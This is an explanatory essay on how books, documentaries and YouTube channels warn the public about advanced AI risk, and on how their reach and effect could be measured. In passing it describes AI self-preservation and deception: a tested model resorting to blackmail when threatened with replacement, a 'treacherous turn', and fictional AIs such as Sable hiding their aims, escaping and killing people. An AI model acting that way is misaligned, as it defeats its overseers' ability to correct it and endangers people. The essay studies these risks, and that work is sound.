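# Popular books, documentaries and non-specialist communicators in public understanding of advanced AI risk

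## Who warns the public about advanced AI, and what would it mean to do it better?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems at or beyond human ability cause a catastrophe. Much of the public argument concerns loss of control, in which AI systems come to act outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Existential risk is a narrower term for human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Some of the people who warn about these risks build AI, while others are historians, journalists, film directors or bloggers. Whether the second group warns the public better is an open question, and it needs to be clarified before evidence can help answer it.

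Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. The research group AI Impacts regularly asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences how likely it is that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only about one in ten of the researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Estimates from well-known figures vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)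 lists the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%.

It would be easy to take "10%" for a consensus, since the number keeps turning up. But it turns up attached to different events. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment with no deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans within a decade, and also that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which draws on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave 10% to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100, and only on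 the assumption that AI progresses rapidly. With slow progress the figure was 2%. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but there a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count. (Asking a chatbot doesn't help. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, which he thinks plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written.)

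Some people object to warning the public about advanced AI at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative futures distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

### Technologists, generalists and storytellers

A technologist is a speaker whose standing comes from researching, building or selling AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) covers two examples from September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%.

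A generalist communicator, such as a journalist or someone with a video channel, explains AI to the public without being an AI specialist. A storyteller works mainly through characters and events, in fiction or documentary. One person can be both a technologist and a storyteller, because "technologist" and "generalist" describe where a speaker's standing comes from, while "storyteller" describes how the speaker works.

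Hinton and Stuart Russell are technologists, even though they also speak to the public. Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, and he has written a popular book and appeared in documentaries. Hinton gives television interviews.

Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his popular book with Nate Soares argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Some readers first encountered him through his very long Harry Potter fan fiction. It is sensible to classify his works rather than him, since he writes as a technologist in the book and as a storyteller in the fiction.

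The historian Yuval Noah Harari is a generalist, and so is Tim Urban, who explained superintelligence on his blog with stick figures. A diligent generalist can still acquire a good deal of what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently with specialists in a field without being able to contribute to it. Tristan Harris is a less clear case. He was a design ethicist at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, so his standing comes from the technology industry but not from AI research. That makes him a generalist by the definition, but an audience that hears "former Google insider" may well treat him as a technologist. Anyone who studies his effect therefore has to record which label the audience saw.

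Daniel Roher, who directed *Navalny*, is a storyteller, but his 2026 documentary about AI also features technologists. It follows him as he prepares to become a father and interviews leading AI experts. Technologists also appear in films made by Palisade Research, a non-profit that has released interviews with current and former staff of the big AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, when marketing comes up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

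Phuong's remark bears on source credibility, which means how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. An audience can rate a speaker highly on one and not the other. Few people doubt that an AI company's researcher knows the subject, but they may doubt the motive. The Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who think the big companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that keeps new competitors out. A film director doesn't draw a salary from an AI company, but he does have a financial interest in selling tickets, and he has to rely on the people he interviews for technical expertise.

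### What "effective" can mean

Suppose a warning works. What has changed? It could be any of seven things, and they move separately.

Awareness means having heard of the issue, and awareness of AI in general can hardly rise further in the United States. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 95% of American adults have heard at least a little about AI. Concern is how worried people say they are. Half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, but most of that concern has little to do with advanced AI risk. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and the largest group, 27%, wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections. Only 17% mentioned loss of control, or about one in ten of all adults.

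Estimated probability is the chance a person gives to the catastrophe. Even specialists' estimates vary with the wording of the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and co-authors, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among a person's other concerns. Concern can be high while salience is low, because answering a pollster takes little effort and people have limited attention. Yam describes AI as "not front of mind" for the general public, and a third of Pew's respondents could not say whether it would benefit or harm them personally.

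People who worry about AI risk don't always support policies to reduce it. Public First, a polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Those groups total 63%, but only 48% of the sample wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk and did not ask for a pause. Mobilisation goes further than policy support, because it means acting by signing, donating, protesting or contacting a representative. For example, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to coordinate a slowdown.

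That leaves accurate understanding, which is whether people can say correctly what the warning was and how sure anyone is of it. Hubinger's post shows how a warning can raise awareness without being accurately understood. He gave "greater than 10%" as a personal view about the next decade, and later added that the risk from today's models remains low. Anthropic had endorsed no such number, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out. The post made headlines, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article says that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" put the chance above 10% "this decade". This attributes one man's view to several people and shortens the period from ten years to under five, apparently because the summary combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. A reader who remembers that sentence would be more aware than before, and possibly more worried,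 but would be wrong about what Hubinger said.

Experts disagree so widely that nobody can mark a person's probability estimate as right or wrong. But a researcher can check whether the person knows that experts disagree, or whether they can tell claims about future systems from claims about current ones.

### What a study can prove

Take a simple question: does a certain hour-long film raise concern about AI?

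In a randomised experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people to watch either the film or something unrelated, then questions everyone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in politics, temperament and recent reading. If the film group ends up more worried than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the film. Of the common study designs, only this one supports such a claim without many further assumptions.

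A before-and-after survey of the same viewers, with no comparison group, can show that their views changed but not why. If a researcher had surveyed a cinema audience on 7 September 2026 and again a week later, Coxon's resignation would have fallen in between, and one of his posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. The researcher could not have separated the effect of the film from the effect of the news. Surveying people minutes before and after the screening mostly removes this problem, but others remain.

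In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate short scenarios about AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. Perhaps knowledge makes people less afraid, or perhaps people who fear AI don't go to work on it, a possibility that Yam and her interviewer also raise. Among experts, however, more knowledge of AI safety went with more concern. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. The ideas may alarm people, or people who are already alarmed may read about them. Both surveys are correlational and measured knowledge and attitudes at one time, so neither can predict how a course or a film would affect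 someone's views.

Researchers can use a focus group, a moderated discussion among a handful of people, to learn which words people use, what they misunderstand and which comparisons come to mind. Pew's written answers gave a little of the same information, as a notable share of respondents mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a focus group is too small to show how common a reaction is, and a person who mentions *The Terminator* may have been uneasy about machines before seeing it.

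Three problems recur across these designs. One is the demand effect, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just watched an hour about human extinction and is then asked "How worried are you about AI?" can guess the hoped-for answer. Randomisation doesn't remove this effect, because the control group, who watched a film about bees, got no such hint. Researchers can reduce it by asking the questions in a seemingly unrelated survey some days later, or by measuring actions that require money or effort.

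The second problem is self-selection. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard, and before anyone had spoken to them, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap. How such an audience responds to an event is a poor guide to how people who would never have come would respond.

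The third is that effects fade. Most experiments measure people within minutes, and an effect of ten points as they leave the cinema may be two points a month later. Checking this requires surveying the same people again, and some of them will not reply. If those who reply are the ones the film affected most, the effect will look more durable than it was.

### Speaker, form and content

If a perfect experiment, with random assignment and no demand effects, showed that a director's documentary raises concern more than a researcher's lecture, would that mean directors are better than researchers at warning the public?

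The experiment can't isolate the speaker's effect, because the film and the lecture also differ in form and content. The film has music, faces and a plot, while the lecture has slides. The film may dwell on one family's future while the lecture goes through an argument about machine goals. The table illustrates the combined effect with invented numbers for two imaginary audiences, assuming that speaker, form and content each add some points to a 100-point scale of concern.

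| Points added to concern (all invented) | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher as speaker | 6 | 2 |
| Director as speaker | 2 | 6 |
| Lecture as form | 1 | 3 |
| Film as form | 7 | 3 |
| The lecture's content | 1 | 3 |
| The film's content | 3 | 3 |
| Total: researcher's lecture | 8 | 8 |
| Total: director's documentary | 12 | 12 |
| Total: the same film with the researcher as speaker | 16 | 8 |

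In both audiences the documentary scores 12 points and the lecture 8. The director accounts for the whole gap in audience B, but in audience A he lowers the documentary's score by four points and it still beats the lecture. Someone who saw only the scores for the lecture and the documentary could not tell the audiences apart, because the four-point gap is the sum of three unknown differences, and infinitely many combinations add up to four.

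The bottom row resolves the ambiguity, because changing only the film's presenter raises audience A's concern and lowers audience B's. To measure the effects of speaker, form and content, a researcher would make eight versions, covering every combination of two speakers, two forms and two sets of content, and randomly assign people to them. That is expensive, and some of the versions are odd to produce. Content is especially hard to keep constant, because a director who turns an argument into a film will drop the steps that don't film well.

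Even the eight versions might not give a single number for the speaker's effect. The table assumes that the effects of the parts add up, but for real audiences they may not. A researcher's reputation, for example, could matter a great deal in a bare lecture but hardly at all in a gripping film.

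## Which books, films and channels carried the warning, and how many people did they reach?

James Barrat had made television documentaries before he wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013), one of the earliest popular books to treat advanced AI mainly as a danger. The first chapter tells the story of the Busy Child, a self-improving AI that runs on a supercomputer and becomes smarter than the people who built it. It finds that they have cut it off from the internet and starts working out how to get free. The rest is mostly reporting. Barrat interviews researchers and explains an argument he took largely from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because machines with quite different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

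Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, went much deeper in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could care only about making paperclips. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can correct it. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl, but the rest is demanding, and much of its fame came from other people talking about it. Elon Musk, for instance, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

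In January 2015 Tim Urban published two long essays on his blog, Wait But Why, which rely on Bostrom and quote Barrat. He draws intelligence as a staircase where humans stand a little above chimpanzees and a superintelligence stands far out of sight. He also tells the story of Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write notes that look handwritten, and that kills everyone so it can go on writing them. Barrat, Bostrom and Urban make nearly the same argument, Barrat as a reporter, Bostrom as a philosopher and Urban with cartoons. Comparing their readers could have helped researchers see how presentation affects people's response to the argument, but nobody measured those readers.

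### Popular books and a talk, 2017 to 2024

Max Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. He opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team whose AI earns money online, builds a media empire and ends up running the world. He then describes a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that the field's standard method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise gets more dangerous as machines get more capable, because people can't write down everything they care about. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want, because they would have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

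Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, interviewed many researchers for *The Alignment Problem* (2020). He starts with things that had already gone wrong, such as a risk score in American courts that critics accused of racial bias, and builds up to machines that competently pursue the wrong goal. The book therefore introduces loss of control as an extreme form of a familiar problem, without starting from science fiction.

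Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" in San Francisco in March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and then put it online. Both had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, and they presented AI as the next round of the same commercial race. Near the start, they told the audience that half of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI at 10% or more.

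Yuval Noah Harari devotes much of *Nexus* (2024) to older information networks, including the making of the Bible, the European witch-hunts and Stalin's bureaucracy, before he turns to computers. His main claim about AI is that, unlike a printing press, it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, so it joins human networks as a new kind of member. His worries include extinction and democracies losing the ability to hold a conversation.

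For most of these books, there is no good public estimate of readership. Publishers seldom release sales figures, trade trackers sell theirs to subscribers, and bestseller lists rank books against that week's competition without giving numbers. Some copies sold may also never be read. Harari's publishers advertise sales in the tens of millions, but that total covers all his books, and a large share of it is *Sapiens*, which is mainly about the human past.

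### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book is short, at 231 pages according to a review in India's Business Standard, and the audiobook lasts about six hours. In the Japanese review *触媒としての人工知能*, yomoyomo (2026) contrasts this with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which is longer than *War and Peace*, and takes the brevity as a sign that the authors wanted to reach ordinary readers.

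The first of the book's three parts gives the argument, which Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss article, sets out in steps. Engineers grow modern AI systems more than they build them. They feed data to an enormous neural network, adjust it and see what results, so even the leading laboratories understand their own systems only superficially. Training also shapes how a system behaves, and its goals form as a by-product. The authors' favourite comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes by giving them sexual desire, among other things. This worked on the savannah, but contraception later allowed humans to satisfy that desire without passing on their genes.

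An AI might likewise appear to pursue its makers' goal during training and then do something else in the world. Instrumental convergence would apply to it too, since it would need certain things whatever its goal, much as a driver needs petrol whatever the destination. Watson stresses that systems need only keep improving until they surpass people across the board, even if no AI suddenly starts rewriting itself. The authors conclude that people would then lose.

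It is still hard to see how a program on a server could kill anyone, so the second part of the book tells a story to show how. A fictional company, Galvanic, gives its new AI, Sable, enormous computing power for one long run on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable works out that it has aims its makers don't share, and it hides this. Copies of it later get out, obtain money and hire or manipulate people. Sable sets off a pandemic that leaves survivors dependent on its medical help, so they give it more computers. By the end, Sable no longer needs humans, and they are all dead.

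Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the Sable story as a forecast. They think humanity is like an amateur playing a strong chess program, who can't predict the program's moves but can predict the loss. Their confidence therefore depends entirely on the argument in the first part. If that argument is wrong, the story gives no reason to expect a disaster, though a reader who found it gripping may not notice that.

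In the third part, the authors explain why they expect engineers to fail. One of their historical examples, according to yomoyomo, is the Chernobyl reactor. They then call for an international ban on building superintelligence, with controls on the specialised chips it would need. El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026) describes the book as sombre in tone but clearly written, with plenty of accessible examples.

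Reviewers disagreed about both the book's thesis and its writing. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who admires the book, collects their responses. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called it clear and compelling. The journalist Matthew Yglesias accepted that building superintelligence with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous, but he found it hard to believe that the odds of survival were near zero. Shakeel Hashim agreed with the message but found the prose painful, and another commentator complained about the number of parables. The New York Times and the science writer Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, both reviewed the book harshly. According to yomoyomo's summary, Becker thinks the idea of an AI that grabs power and resources without limit projects a billionaire's appetite onto a machine.

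Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call the book an "instant bestseller" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, and both yomoyomo and Watson report that it made the New York Times list. For the reasons above, we can't infer the number of readers from this. But the book reached people far outside its first audience. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon both praised it, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. Spanish and Japanese editions followed that spring. The same subject drew the Harvard audience whose initial estimates of the risk were so high.

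Some people met the argument without opening the book, so book sales don't capture its full reach. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of a conversation in Berkeley with both authors and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. According to yomoyomo, Sanders asked for the worst case, and Yudkowsky answered that AI would eventually stop needing humans and discard them. When Sanders asked what "discard" meant, Yudkowsky told him to take it as everyone dying. One of the senator's staff asked why nobody would simply turn the AI off, and Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI would do nothing alarming for as long as it needed people to run the power stations.

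### *The AI Doc* and its father-to-be

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article the festival published on its website, that the team first spoke to about 140 people and Roher then interviewed more than 40 of them.

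Roher's Oscar for *Navalny* helped with access, in the view of ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic all sat down with him. Musk agreed to take part and never turned up, and Mark Zuckerberg didn't return the call. (Silverstein has both men declining.)

Roher himself guides the viewer through these interviews, wanting to know what sort of world his son will be born into. Because he knows little about AI, he can begin by asking what it is, which his experts find surprisingly hard to answer. His impending fatherhood also makes their general claims personal. Harris tells him that some people he knows who work on AI risk don't expect their children to see high school. Altman says that he isn't scared, and that he is expecting a baby too. Someone else assures Roher that there has never been a better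 time to have a child. Tyrell was also expecting, and the two directors' babies were born a week apart. Roher told the Sundance audience that it was "really a film about my family".

The film features both pessimists and optimists, and Roher goes back and forth between them. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes rapid montages, some of them animated by hand, and deadpan comedy in Roher's reactions. He is speechless when he hears about an AI model that resorted to blackmail after a threat to replace it, in a staged test with an invented engineer as the victim. Later the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promotes "data-driven optimism". The directors also cover deepfakes, lost jobs and the electricity and water that data centres use.

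Roher ends up calling himself an "apocaloptimist", meaning that he takes the danger seriously but thinks people can still change what happens. ScreenAnarchy's critic found this noncommittal on the surface but also a reflection of how uncertain things are. Metro Weekly's critic was less balanced than the film, finding the people who promised an end to scarcity naive and the doomsayers more realistic. Engadget's reviewer, in *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, thought the film was for people who occasionally use a chatbot and don't know why anyone objects to it, and wanted more from critics of the industry such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru. The warning is open-ended enough that viewers can interpret it differently, so a study of the film's message would partly have to ask them what they took from it.

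It also makes the film awkward to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because the two works differ in content as well as in speaker and form. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain and ask for a ban, while Roher leaves the cinema audience with divided experts and some hope. Roher's view may have changed since. By October 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, he told an interviewer "I'm really scared", as Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) reports.

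### Who saw it

Box office revenue is the closest figure here to an audited one, because studios report ticket sales. *The AI Doc* took $646,020 in its opening weekend in 786 cinemas, or $822 per cinema, according to The Numbers, a site that tracks film revenue. Revenue fell by 61% in the second weekend, and the total after 14 days was $1,271,825. Assuming an average ticket price of $12, about 106,000 people went, and the average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Fewer than one in 2,000 American adults saw the film in a cinema during those two weeks.

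Far more people may have watched at home. Universal released the film for home viewing on 14 April, and by mid-September it was on Netflix, Amazon Prime and other services. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure refers to people with access, not viewers, and one reader in Australia replied that she couldn't find the film anywhere she could watch it. The Center published no viewer count, and it has an interest in the film's success. Three of its co-founders appear on screen, and its page for the film, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide and invites viewers to join a campaign it calls the Human Movement. Netflix publishes half-yearly viewing hours for much of its catalogue, so a usable figure for the second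 half of 2026 may still appear.

### Popular works that warn about something else

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for several unrelated kinds of software, and that chatbots string together plausible words without understanding them. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both promote the technology, because both tell the public that it is nearly all-powerful. They want readers to focus instead on lost work, surveillance and bad automated decisions.

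Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more measured in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They try to separate the tools that work from those that can't, and they spend a chapter on existential risk, doubting the usual case for it. *Ghost in the Machine*, also from 2026, is the sceptical counterpart to Roher's documentary. According to Engadget, it connects eugenics directly to Silicon Valley. Its distributors planned a summer cinema run and an autumn broadcast on PBS.

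In *Obsolete* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely treats "existing harm or existential threat?" as a false choice and puts the companies' race to replace human workers at the centre. Roher's film also features both camps, with Bender among the interviewees.

Anyone measuring the effect of these works has to take the sceptics into account. Someone who finishes *The AI Con* and someone who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares may well both tell a pollster that they are more concerned about AI than before, even though the first thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch and the second thinks it will kill their children. A question about general concern would not distinguish between them.

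### What the technologists published themselves

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Company heads also signed, as did Yudkowsky and Soares, although Business Standard notes that the two thought it a severe understatement. El Español's reviewer nevertheless quotes the sentence as the emphatic conclusion of their book. The employees' letter of July 2026 went further and asked for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries.

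These texts are short and spread mostly through newspapers. Their audience is hard to compare with a film's because views and ticket sales measure different things. The Coxon post, with 24.1 million views, reached over 200 times as many people as bought a cinema ticket for *The AI Doc*, if each view was a different person. But the platform counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. If people looked at the post for five seconds on average, it received about 2 million minutes of attention, against roughly 11 million for 106,000 people who sat through a 104-minute film.

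Warnings from technologists and from everyone else were connected. Roher's film consists largely of technologists talking. Barrat got his argument from researchers, Urban got his from Barrat and Bostrom, and Musk sent readers to Bostrom.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put such comparisons on a common scale. GiveWell ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, mostly in global health, and Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, attempted something similar for YouTube channels about AI risk. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

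quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three factors give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watch a third of a video on average. Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for people with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in their careers. Most values fall between 1 and 10, though an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Fidelity covers how well the video gets its point across and how important the point is. A score of 1 matches the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. Another video scores a quarter if someone would trade four minutes of it for one minute of his. Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the scorer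 wants the public to hear.

Abramovitch and Chen then divide by cost. They count unpaid work at a market wage, because otherwise a creator living on savings could look efficient, and they subtract advertising and sponsorship income.

*Writing Doom* (2024) makes a convenient example. Suzy Shepherd's short film is about television writers who must make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. It lasts 27 minutes and had 507,000 views when a reader of the analysis did the sum. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

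507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

The film won a $20,000 prize. If it cost the same amount to make, it produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. That cost is a guess, because nobody in the exchange knew whether the prize had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. If the film cost twice as much, the figure would be 114.

Abramovitch and Chen judge AI safety videos against other ways of buying viewers' time. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising would buy about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million viewers, would also buy about 8, or 24 if an American viewer counts triple. These figures exclude the cost of making the video. The better AI safety channels reached 150 to 300 viewer-minutes per dollar after adjustment for quality. The best value came from channels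 that earned some of their own money and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had large audiences but ranked only eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million.

### The weights decide the ranking

The subjective factors are multiplied together, so modest disagreements about them can produce large differences in the result. The table covers *Writing Doom* and two creators whose figures appear in the analysis or its comments. Miles has an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million over ten years. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok as The Inside View, objected to his score. He reported 4.15 million viewer-minutes, and Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000.

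| Adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar | No weights | Weights close to Abramovitch's | Weights close to Trazzi's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles's videos | 32 | 379 (weight 12) | 126 (weight 4) |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 | 228 (weight 1, assumed) | 228 (weight 1, assumed) |
| The Inside View's TikTok clips | 160 | 16 (weight 0.1) | 160 (weight 1) |

Miles ranks last in the first column, first in the middle one and last again in the final one, though his viewing time is the same in all three. In the middle column, each of his viewers counts as 12 ordinary people. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles. Three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch found nearly all of these people at a couple of social venues in San Francisco, which he concedes skews the result, and Trazzi pointed out that Miles was for years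 almost the only AI safety YouTuber. Trazzi also thought Miles's audience should not be weighted three times as heavily as that of Rational Animations. In the last column, both audiences have a weight of 4.

Trazzi's figure for himself deserves the same suspicion. He first gave his clips a weight of 2, then halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. He defended the lower weight with data showing that most watch time came from clips over a minute long and that 61% of his viewers were over 35. Abramovitch and Chen expected such arguments and published their spreadsheet so that people could enter their own weights.

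The inputs that look objective also had problems, so the ranking is unreliable even for someone who accepts every weight. The original entry for the TikTok clips was about a tenth of what it should have been, because Abramovitch had asked for watch time, received view counts and estimated the watch time. One podcast's entry counted all 17 million views of its parent channel, but Trazzi counted about a million for the podcast itself. He also doubted that people watch a third of a long podcast, because viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% on average.

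### Watch time and changed minds

A more basic complaint is that the formula measures exposure, and someone can watch for ten minutes without changing their beliefs. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute affects a viewer much less than the first, which would mean the formula gives far too much credit to a long podcast with a devoted audience. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever acted on a one-minute video, while people do change course after long videos and books. That is a reasonable guess, but it also concedes that he cares about what viewers do afterwards and is using minutes as a proxy for it.

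Trazzi proposed counting actions directly. His example was Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video in May 2025 about how quickly one can email a political representative about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. Rational Animations made a video with the same campaign group, ControlAI, that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced many fewer emails. The whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email, which probably explains most of the difference. Its viewers may also have been unusually willing to send one. Counting emails also misses slower effects, such as a video that leads someone into a new career over three years.

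80,000 Hours has published unusually full figures for its channel, AI in Context, which began in 2025. The former actor Aric Floyd presents the first long video, which retells *AI 2027*. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. People had watched it for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million viewer-minutes, more than seven times the estimate above for *The AI Doc* in cinemas. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", reached 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours, at a reported 39 cents per hour.

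The average viewer watched 29% of the first video and 35% of the second, close to the one third that Abramovitch assumed for everybody. The team's explanations for the success are that the first video tells a story, that it looks like cinema, and that Floyd is likeable and knows the subject. They can't tell how much each of these contributed, and they had also announced the video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, many of whom presumably cared about AI already.

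The team also writes that it lacks good data on who is watching and on whether anyone behaves differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that guess, the 11 cents spent per hour of video buys the equivalent of between 12 seconds and 20 minutes of reading.

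## Whom do people trust about AI, and how do audiences differ?

Watch time also doesn't show whom an audience trusts. A pollster can find out by asking people where they get their information about AI and, separately, whose guidance they would trust. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers both questions. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

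Respondents' most common sources of information were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, they most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies. They also had a fair amount of trust in AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

These lists differ partly because social media is a channel and a university researcher is a speaker. Someone who watches Geoffrey Hinton's interviews on YouTube could name social media as the source and a university researcher as the person they trust. The poll therefore suggests that the most trusted speakers often reach people through somebody else's platform, article or film, but it doesn't show that people distrust what they watch.

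The sponsor's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports a combined figure of 69% for trust in university researchers, non-profit researchers and international bodies. The share who would trust a university researcher is therefore at most 69%, and probably much lower.

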